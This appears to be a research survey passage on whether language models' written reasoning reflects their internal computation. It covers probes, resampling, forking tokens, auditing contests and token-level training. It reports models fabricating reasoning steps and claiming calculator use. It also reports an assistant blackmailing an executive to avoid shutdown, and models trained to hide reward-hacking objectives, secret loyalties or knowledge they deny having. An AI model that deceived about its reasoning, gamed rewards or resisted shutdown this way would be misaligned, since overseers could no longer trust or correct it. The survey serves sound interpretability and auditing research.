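Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare its written arithmetic with its internal computation. In some cases the model performed the steps it wrote down. In others it made up the steps or worked backwards from an answer that a person had suggested.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the two kinds of unfaithful case. The researchers gave Haiku a difficult calculation and a proposed solution to check. Haiku wrote steps that confirmed a wrong solution, and the graph showed that it had derived them from that solution. When it was given no proposed solution, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed only a guess.

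A model can easily work backwards from a suggested answer when the last step of a calculation is simple. Suppose the last step is to multiply by 5 and the user has suggested that the answer is 4. If the model writes 0.8 as the result of the difficult step before the multiplication, it will reach 4, whatever the true result of that step is. This resembles backward planning in a couplet, because the model chooses earlier tokens to suit a later one, but here the suggested answer is already in the prompt.

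If changing the suggested answer also changes the intermediate steps, someone could suspect from outputs alone that the model is reasoning backwards from it. But the graph shows how the suggestion affected a particular step in a particular run. These case studies show that models can reason backwards, but not how often they do.

### Reading the answer before the text reveals it

If a model has settled on its answer early, researchers may be able to decode it while the model is still writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried this on two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps. The researchers cut each chain of thought off at various points and predicted the model's final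 answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point. It learned which positions to give most weight, because probes that read a single position did little better than chance.
- A prompt interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or reported that the text didn't yet settle the matter.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were already highly accurate at the start of the reasoning, long before the reader of the text could name an answer. On the science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning, with zero meaning that they rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science. GPT-OSS-120B scored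 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder science questions, the reader's accuracy lagged behind the probe's for this model.

On a history question, for example, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with more than 90 per cent confidence as soon as the prompt ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a programming question, by contrast, the probe at first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

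The gap on easy questions partly reflects how the test worked. The researchers discouraged the reader from working out the answer independently, but anyone who knows the answer to a recall question can guess what a strong model will say. The gap therefore measures how much the model has disclosed, rather than how much an outsider could predict. The forced answers are stronger evidence because they show that the model often reaches the same answer without the rest of its text. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident, the model kept 97 per cent of its accuracy and generated 68 per cent fewer tokens.

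Some of the text on easy questions is genuine reasoning. When the probe was confident throughout, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation about half as often per step as it did otherwise. These remarks therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, though they didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

Decoding an answer early doesn't show that the decoded information produces it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does for a model's decision about whether to call a tool, meaning an external program. A linear probe could read the decision from the activations, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model along the direction for that decision reversed it in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often then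 wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

The wide range means that the early decision only sometimes determines the action. When steering does change the action, the reasoning still leads sensibly to the new one, so a reader cannot tell from the prompt or the reasoning why the action changed.

Very simple probes can serve for such tests. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) averages the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step", separately for yes and no answers, and uses the difference between the two averages as its probe. This probe is far too simple to run a copy of the model. In earlier work cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, Cox found that linear probes could predict answers before the explanation began, and that models made to change their answers invented facts to support the new ones.

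However, access to the activations doesn't always help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges explanations by whether they predict what a model does when its prompt changes. The researchers found many new cases of unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, as well as cases where the reasoning left out important parts of a decision. On Qwen3-8B, interpretability tools gave no better predictions than the transcript alone. This is one small model, but it shows that current tools can't always recover what the written reasoning leaves out.

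### When the steps have to be written

In most of these failures, the model could have answered the question or used the hint without writing anything. A defender of the token-level description can reply that if a problem is hard enough to need more sequential steps than fit into one forward pass, the written text has to carry the intermediate results. The text would then be a cause of the answer, even if it left out other causes.

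In an early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, which the model rarely solved without reasoning.

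The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent and chose a wrong option. The correct figure was still in the question, so the model was relying on its written step. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the model used the content of the text rather than a code hidden in its wording.

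These edits change tokens, so the policy π determines their effects. "It got 6 because the working contains 20" is a token-level explanation, and it correctly predicts what happens when someone edits the working.

The research organisation METR tested the reply more directly in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others were puzzles, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how well the model could decipher each clue without written reasoning. The three clues it copied from earlier experiments were trivial for every model tested, so the models had no need to write about them.

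Among 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient because a model can meet it while giving a false reason for its calculation. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes by writing that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7. When the standard required acknowledging the clue, models did not meet it reliably, even with complex clues.

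The argument from necessity predicts this difference. The text has to contain the intermediate results, but it doesn't have to include the reason for computing them. METR thinks that showing the steps may be enough for monitoring in practice, but the steps alone don't explain why the model chose them.

METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The result held up against modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning, but the models date from 2025. However, the J-space experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest the same thing, since suppression harmed its mathematics less when it wrote out its working.

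Different models need written steps for different problems. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most tasks, and that models of every size relied on it less for easier sums. In Boppana and colleagues' tests on recall questions, the probe could predict the largest model's answer almost from the start, but its accuracy on a 1.5-billion-parameter version stayed near chance until the second half of the reasoning. As models become able to do more in a single forward pass, they can solve more problems without writing out intermediate results.

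## How far outputs alone explain and predict behaviour

A single chain of thought may leave out what influenced the answer, but researchers can also study many continuations by resampling. They have the model continue from any point in its text a hundred times and count how often each outcome occurs. This requires no access to activations, because everything it measures follows from the policy π. Resampling provides the best evidence that a token-level description can explain behaviour as well as predict it.

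### Tokens at which the answer forks

Most of the tokens a model might have written instead of the actual one would change only the wording. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens, which change how the response is likely to end. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question step by step, always taking the most probable token. This answer is the base path.
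2. At each position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that the model could have written there, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent.
3. The model continues the text 30 times from each of those tokens.
4. A second model extracts the final answer from every continuation.

This gives an outcome distribution o(t), the probability of each final answer just before token t. If o(t, w) is the distribution once the model has written token w at that position, then

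o(t) = Σ π(w | text before t) × o(t, w)

where the sum runs over the possible tokens w. In reinforcement learning terms, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the share of correct answers in o(t) is the value V of that state. The share in o(t, w) is Q for token w, and the difference between them is the token's advantage. A forking token is therefore not the same as a high-entropy token, which some reinforcement learning methods single out, because a model can be very unsure which of two synonyms to write without any effect on its answer.

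One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until token 34, the most probable final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At that token the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June in a different year, and nearly all continuations then gave her as the answer. The model's measured confidence would have been about 40 per cent at the first token and about 100 per cent at the last.

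In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives the right answer, 8.9 metres per second squared, but then wrote the result as 9.8. For the first digit, it had given 9 a probability of 54 per cent and 8 a probability of 29 per cent. Some forks were less obvious. In a problem about electricity use, the most probable answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or "by" after "weekly consumption".

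Bigelow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They then used a statistical model to estimate whether the outcome distribution changed suddenly anywhere along the base path.

| Task | Questions with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
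| Multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% |
| Open-ended mathematics problems | 27% |
| Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Track which way up a coin is | 0% |

In most of the remaining cases, the model favoured one answer from start to finish.

Small samples can produce apparent forks by chance. If two answers are equally likely, the share estimated from 30 continuations will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. *Forking Fast* (2026) deals with this by assuming that outcome distributions stay nearly constant for long stretches and change sharply between them, and fitting that pattern to the noisy counts. With this assumption, the analysis needs far fewer tokens than the roughly one million that Bigelow and colleagues used for a single base path.

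Forks may reveal a difference between language models and people. Someone who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" won't usually change the story to fit, but a model might. On this interpretation, models decide what to say as they write, rather than planning it as people do.

A fork shows that the answer was still open at that point, but a model can have one or more plans and still fork. In the constructed example, "He works as" leads to "accountant" 60 per cent of the time. The probability rises to 86 per cent after "an" and falls to zero after "a", so the article is a forking token. Both the frequency network and the noun-first network produce these probabilities, so resampling can't distinguish them, because it measures only π.

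### Sentences that change a solution

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer, so resampling at every token takes a lot of compute. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled at the start of each sentence instead. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences each.

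To measure how much a sentence matters, the researchers deleted it and everything after it, then had the model continue from that point 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of clearly different meaning and compared their final answers with those of 100 continuations that followed the original sentence. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers.

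The sentences that mattered most by this measure stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. Sentences that carried out calculations were the most common type but mattered less. Forcing the model to answer early gave the opposite ranking. A calculation immediately changes the answer the model would give if stopped there, but the plan before it may have made the calculation almost inevitable.

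In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first on course to answer 20. But the first 6 becomes 110 in binary, since its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. The model's chance of reaching that answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal first. Forced answers did not reveal this turning point, because the model had not yet calculated anything at sentence 13.

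"It got 19 because it decided to go through decimal" is a real explanation that refers only to text. It implies that the model would have been much less likely to answer 19 if it had written a different sentence there, and the resampling confirms this.

Bogdan and colleagues also compared this resampling measure with two measures from inside the network. The first identifies the few earlier sentences that some attention heads concentrate on. Those sentences tended to have more influence on later text under resampling, but the average correlation was only 0.22. The second is how much the probabilities of later tokens change when the researchers block all attention to one sentence. It agreed with resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

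These correlations are low partly because the methods measure different things. Blocking attention to a sentence measures its direct effect, while resampling also includes its effects through the sentences that follow. Resampling is also noisy, and blocking attention creates a condition that never occurred in the network's training. Still, influence estimated from outputs is at best a rough guide to which sentences the network is using at a given moment.

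### When the model repeats what researchers remove

When a sentence is removed from a model's output, the model may write the same thing again a few lines later, so removing it once can understate its importance. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore removed a sentence repeatedly until its content no longer reappeared, and counted how many attempts this took. They then measured how the outcome changed in the continuations where the content never reappeared.

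They applied this to the test in which an email assistant can blackmail the executive who plans to shut it down. They took 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Some responses contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader might take as the motive.

Sentences declaring self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly affected the decision (the KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan, such as an email threatening to expose the executive's affair, had more influence. In these models, declarations of self-preservation appear to accompany the decision as justification rather than lead to it.

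This result is valuable because a reader couldn't have discovered it from one response. But it concerns the sentence and may not apply to the motive. An internal representation of the threat to the model could affect its decision whether or not the model writes about the threat. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't rule this out. The blackmail attempts that followed the suppression of internal concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

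Macar and colleagues also compared resampling with the older practice of editing a chain of thought by hand. They tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in other contexts. Most had effects close to zero. The researchers then resampled at the same point until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and, for some meanings, eliminated blackmail.

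The model ignored handwritten insertions in 24.5 per cent of blackmail cases and its own resampled sentences in 11.4 per cent. Handwritten edits can therefore make written reasoning look less important than it is. The policy π covers both kinds of text, but handwritten sentences may be so unlike what the model would write that their effect is weak evidence of how it ordinarily reasons.

Resampling is a proper experiment because the token-level state is complete. All continuations start from the same text, which fixes the activations, so they differ only in the random choice of tokens. This means no hidden state can cause both the sentence and the answer. In most fields, comparing cases with and without an event is risky because a hidden factor may have caused both the event and the outcome. With resampling, it is still hard to tell which part of the sentence affected the answer, since a sentence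 that expresses doubt may also mention a new fact.

### Tracing a hint and a bias through the text

Resampling can also help in studying unfaithful reasoning. Macar and colleagues used 40 exam questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a response that gave this answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the opinion from the prompt, supplied the first sentence of the response, then the first two, and so on, and had the model continue 100 times from each point.

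The model gave the hinted answer more often as researchers supplied more of the response, even though the hint had been removed. On most questions, the proportion of hinted answers rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall. It also made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often with a hint than without.

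This supports the view that hints gradually influence a model's reasoning, rather than the reasoning only justifying an answer that was already fixed. It also shows that much of the hint's effect comes through the text itself. However, the researchers selected questions where the hint worked and one response for each, so the results don't show how common this gradual influence is. Macar and colleagues report that hints of this type fail to change the answer more than 80 per cent of the time.

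They used a similar approach to study bias in hiring. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. Versions of each résumé differed only in the name, which suggested the candidate's gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention such characteristics in their reasoning. The researchers generated 500 responses for each version of eight résumés, grouped similar sentences, and resampled once from every sentence to estimate how each group affected the decision.

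Comments that the candidate was overqualified were among those that most strongly favoured rejection. Sentences that more strongly favoured an interview also tended to be more common for the candidates the model favoured, though the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The regression doesn't use resampling, so it is weaker evidence of cause, but it suggests that a bias the model never states can be detectable in its text when hundreds of responses are compared.

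### Repeated phrases and probable text

Researchers can also learn about a model by comparing many complete responses to one prompt. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) generated 100 responses to each of 80 prompts to compare base models with models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used a program for comparing genetic sequences to align the responses.

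The trained models repeated themselves across responses to the same prompt. For Llama 2 70B, the most common run of ten consecutive pieces of text appeared in about 60 per cent of responses. Many responses shared several long phrases, which Li and colleagues call anchor spans, in the same order but with different text in between. The base model showed no such structure, even when the researchers adjusted sampling randomness so that the two models' responses were about equally varied overall.

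They interpret anchor spans as an implicit blueprint that helps the model keep a long response coherent. The pattern helps with prediction, since someone who has read 100 responses can guess the outline of the next one. But it isn't clear that the model represents the outline before it starts writing. Each anchor span may just be the most probable phrase once the earlier ones are in the text, much as a person can recite a familiar prayer without thinking about the end.

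Li and colleagues also found that linear probes on activations predicted the next few tokens more accurately for the trained models than for base models. But they point out that the trained models' text is already more predictable. Nobody has removed the representation of a later anchor span from these models to see whether the earlier spans change, which is how the rhyme experiments tested for a plan.

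Earlier work predicted models' mistakes from what they were trained to do. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct output is probable, even on tasks where probability should not matter. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was unlikely.

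This prediction about unfamiliar cases succeeded, and it required no knowledge of the network's layers. In a 2024 follow-up, the same researchers tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It performed far better overall, particularly on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text. Training models to reason therefore reduced the effect without removing it. The theory explains why training would produce such errors, but not which computation goes wrong when a model decodes a message.

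### Whether models can predict their own policy

If a model can predict its own outputs better than another model can, it must have access to information about π that the other lacks. Naphade and colleagues tested this with 796 examples of four tasks:

- Predict a particular word of an answer, such as the second, before writing the answer.
- Predict which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
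- Identify which of several similar questions led to a given response.
- Write indirect clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model then has to guess.

The models had to respond without written reasoning, so that they couldn't produce the answer and read off the result. Each model also tried to predict the others' behaviour. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if there were no real advantage.

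The result is only suggestive. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of models (ten or eleven) and for how far the word-prediction task went (up to the third word or the tenth). Nearly all the models scored above 90 per cent on the clue task, so it barely distinguishes between them. A model that correctly predicts its first word may also just be running the computation that would have produced that word, without any separate knowledge of itself.

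A training experiment in the same paper fits this simpler account. Naphade and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. When they asked it what its first or second word would be, it often answered correctly, although the training data contained no questions of this kind. They suggest that the model learned to associate each word with the question, and that this association carried over to questions about the model's own answers.

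The dilemmas are harder to explain this way, because the model has to predict the result of reasoning that hasn't happened yet. When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose after reasoning, its prediction was closer to that eventual choice than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. Naphade and colleagues had to look inside a network to find out why asking for a prediction has this effect. They used Qwen3-32B because GPT-5.2's weights aren't public.

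One experiment compared a run in which the model answered immediately with one in which it predicted its later choice. The two runs diverged at layer 60, where the model spread its attention more widely in the prediction run. Transferring that attention pattern into the immediate run produced 23.9 per cent of the shift in the scores for the two options. This is causal evidence, but it leaves about three quarters of the shift unexplained and may not apply to GPT-5.2. The prediction prompt was also longer, which by itself could spread attention over more tokens.

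Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, asked whether a model's activations reveal its outcome distribution without having to generate all the continuations that resampling requires. Using ten mathematics questions, they trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution of Llama-3.2-3B at each token. One probe used Llama's own activations, and the other used those of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, as it processed the same text.

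Both probes did much better than always guessing the most common answer, which had an error of 0.85. At layer 8, the error was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. So another model's activations on the text provide most of the improvement, but some further information about Llama's future output is easier to extract from Llama's own activations. Part of the gap may be due to Gemma being the smaller model, and the test used only ten questions.

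Zur and colleagues also found that forks affect steering. In a problem about the profit on a book, the word "loss" at token 114 made a wrong answer nearly certain. Before that token, they could often steer the model towards the right answer by changing its activations, but afterwards they almost never could. If this holds generally, researchers can use a token-level measurement to judge when an internal intervention is likely to work, but not which direction in the activations to change.

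### Contests to find hidden behaviour

Researchers have also compared outputs and activations directly, by training a model to hide something and testing which methods uncover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit invented flaws in the reward models that developers use to score responses. One was a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. When asked about its aims, the model did not disclose any of this.

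Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all identified the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. Searching the training data may have helped the successful teams more than studying the activations did, so their success is not clear evidence for internal methods. The objective also appeared in the model's outputs when researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to conceal the objective had less effect.

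Outputs did better in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, who trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

In the results as first published, prefilling worked best in two of the three settings. With this method, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as the start of an admission, and the model completes it. In the third setting, tools that read activations, including the logit lens, worked best.

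*AuditBench* (2026) extended the contest to 56 models with 14 types of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that work from outputs alone, especially those that use other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Tools that read activations helped in some cases. Several tools that had produced useful evidence in separate tests did little to improve the agent's conclusions. Some of these results may therefore reflect how well the agent used its tools rather than how much information the activations contained.

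On the current evidence, outputs are often enough to detect a hidden behaviour, provided that the investigator can choose unusual prompts and write part of the reply (a prefill). The token-level description accounts for this because a model's denial and its admission after a prefill are both part of π, in different states, and ordinary conversations reach only the first. The difficulty is finding the right state. If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 responses to the prompts an investigator uses, a sample of 1,000 responses has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

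These contests are also easier to score than real audits because the researchers know what they planted. Behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be less distinct, and nobody can tell an investigator whether there is more to find.

Successful detection doesn't amount to an explanation, whichever method achieves it. A feature for "female" in the activations may alert an auditor even if the model's advice depends on a different representation. To test whether the advice depends on that feature, a researcher would still have to change it and see whether the advice changes.

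Outputs can similarly mislead people trying to control a model. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.3-70B more altruistic or more inclined to take risks, among other traits. Steering its activations often worked better than basic prompts, but the advantage narrowed when the prompts included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. A prompt and a steering vector can work through different mechanisms, so they might lead to the same choice between a safe prize and a gamble but different choices in a new task.

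The difference also matters to a developer who wants to remove a hidden loyalty they have found in a model. Prefilling can show that the loyalty exists, and after further training it can show whether the model still produces an admission. If it doesn't, the developer still has to find out whether training removed the loyalty or only made the model produce denials more reliably.

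## Evidence from training on tokens and on internal states

A developer who wants to train a hidden loyalty out of a model will probably use reinforcement learning or another method that treats tokens as actions. If the token-level description leaves out something necessary for training, these methods should work poorly, and methods that act on the model's internal states might work better.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

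A reward that arrives after the last token doesn't show which earlier tokens contributed to it. Working this out is called credit assignment. Ideally, each token would get its own advantage, the difference it makes to the expected reward. Resampling can estimate that, but it takes dozens of continuations per token, so developers usually use methods that need less compute.

GRPO, a widely used method, gives every token in a response the same credit. It samples a group of responses to one question and computes

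credit = (reward of this response − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, every token in those two gets a credit of about +1.73, and every token in the other six gets about −0.58. A correct response may contain a mistake that the model later corrected, and the tokens in that mistake also get +1.73. The method can still work because these errors in credit tend to average out over many samples. For example, a phrase that appears once in each of the eight responses gets no net credit.

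Training on human preferences can also assign credit to individual tokens, even if people only compare whole responses. Rafailov and others showed this in *From r to Q\** (2024) for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on ranked pairs of responses. They used the soft Bellman equation to derive the method within the token-level decision process. The credit for a token is then proportional to log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s), where π₀ is the model before this training. When they planted wrong details in a summary, the credit for those tokens dropped and the credit for the others hardly changed, though this was an illustration and not a systematic test.

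Training with tokens as actions improves performance on problems whose answers a program can check. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO, which trains a model this way, raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.5 to 64.2 per cent.

Only a minority of the tokens seems to matter much to such training. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of the model's choice at each position:

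H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Of about a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems, more than half had entropy below 0.01, and 20 per cent had entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a coin toss between two tokens. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait" were typical of the uncertain positions, while the near-certain tokens mostly completed a word or a formula.

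The researchers then trained each of three base models twice using a method related to GRPO, once on all tokens and once on only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

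Training on the other 80 per cent alone gave much worse results.

Most tokens can be left out partly because training would hardly have changed the ones the model was already nearly certain of. When the model writes a token with probability π, the derivative of log π with respect to that token's own score is 1 − π, which is only 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. The gain in the larger models is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on near-certain tokens discourages the model from exploring. But the 32-billion-parameter model also wrote longer responses after the selective training, averaging 7,227 tokens compared with 5,849, so part of its gain may come from the extra written reasoning. The researchers found a similar advantage for a Llama model but call it less convincing because the model scored so low either way.

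The researchers call the uncertain positions forks, although they didn't resample each one to see whether it changes the answer. Anyone can compute entropy from the policy π, so this improvement in training needs no information about activations. The base model's policy also shows roughly where training will act. When training of the 14-billion-parameter model ended, about 87 per cent of the highest-entropy positions were also in the base model's top 20 per cent.

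### A path that next-token training fails to teach

Before any training on rewards, a model learns from existing text by teacher forcing. It predicts each token from the real earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, used a simple path-finding task to show how this can fail.

Their graphs have a start node with several arms, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The model sees the edges, the start and the goal, and has to write the path. Suppose that the start is 5, the goal is 3 and the arms are:

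- 5 → 2 → 9 → 6
- 5 → 7 → 4 → 3
- 5 → 1 → 8 → 10

The correct path is 5, 7, 4, 3. Only the step to 7 is difficult, since each later node follows from the one before it. During training, the model is always given 7 when it predicts 4, so it can learn to look up the next edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. Once a model has learnt the cheat, only the first step still requires it to find the goal, and the training signal from that one token was too weak to teach it how.

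Their models failed at the task. With three arms, a model that guesses the first node and then follows the edges is right a third of the time. To check that the models had learnt the cheat, the researchers gave them a first node from a wrong arm, and the models followed that arm away from the goal. *Looking beyond the next token*, a 2025 paper on these pitfalls, adds that when a model writing its own answer gets the first step wrong, it has to continue from that step, so one error leads to others.

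An ordinary next-token policy can solve this problem perfectly by giving 7 a probability of one and then following the edges, so the token-by-token format does not cause the failure. The task is easier to learn when the path is written backwards from the goal, because there is then only one edge to follow at each step. The training signal can also be changed. In what Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, copies of a meaningless token replace the answer in the model's input, so the model can't see 7 when it predicts 4. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy did not work consistently, but treats it as further evidence against teacher forcing.

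Hanna and Ameisen's explanation for weak planning in pre-trained models has the same structure. When a model has to predict "accountant" during training, the text already contains the "an" before it.

Rewards can teach a model what teacher forcing fails to, if the model sometimes succeeds. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A quarter of the training examples gave the running result after every bit, and the rest gave only the answer. With greedy decoding, the models still did no better than guessing after about ten million examples. Reinforcement learning then quickly brought them to 100 per cent accuracy, unless it began too early.

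The jump follows from the models' probabilities. The models had learnt to reproduce the mix of examples, so under sampling they wrote out the steps and answered correctly a quarter of the time, and guessed the rest of the time. Their accuracy was therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 per cent. If training keeps only correct responses, the share with written steps rises in one round from 25 per cent to 0.25/0.625, or 40 per cent. Greedy decoding switches to written steps once the share passes a third, so a single round can be enough. Tsilivis and colleagues stress that the models were already large enough and that next-token training would have worked with far more examples. In this case, someone who knew only the policy π could have predicted the effect of further training.

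Noci and colleagues propose latent lookahead, which changes the training signal and adds computation. At a chosen position, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in, as in Coconut, for a fixed number of steps before it writes anything. Training requires each of these vectors to predict a token one step further ahead than the one before. The vectors can attend to one another in both directions, so the model can use later predictions to revise the first. It then writes only the first token. The table shows results for two-layer models trained from scratch.

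| Task | Next-token training | With pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which node connects to a root | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Adding layers doesn't have the same effect, since an ordinary model with 32 layers reached only 80 per cent on the small Sudokus. When Noci and colleagues kept the extra steps but removed the training targets for the intermediate vectors, the models still did better than ordinarily trained models, though by less, so both the extra computation and the training targets help.

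The method did little for models that had already been pre-trained. At best, it raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's score on school mathematics from 46.3 to 47.0 per cent, and it brought no improvement on Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models may have learnt to look ahead by themselves. Qwen's poor Sudoku score doesn't fit that suggestion very well, and the method may be hard to teach after pre-training.

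### Rewarding a single layer

Tan and colleagues object that reinforcement learning treats the model as one policy and ignores what happens between the layers. They apply the logit lens to the residual stream at a single layer to get token probabilities, and treat these as a policy that training can improve. For the first 30 training steps on Qwen3-4B, the complete model still writes the responses, but they train layer 6 of 36 to give higher probability to tokens from good responses and lower probability to tokens from bad ones. They then use GRPO for the remaining steps. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

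| Model | Before training | GRPO only | One layer first, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.4% | 55.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5% | 64.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama-OctoThinker-3B | 1.7% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Llama-OctoThinker-8B | 3.8% | 24.1% | 27.8% |

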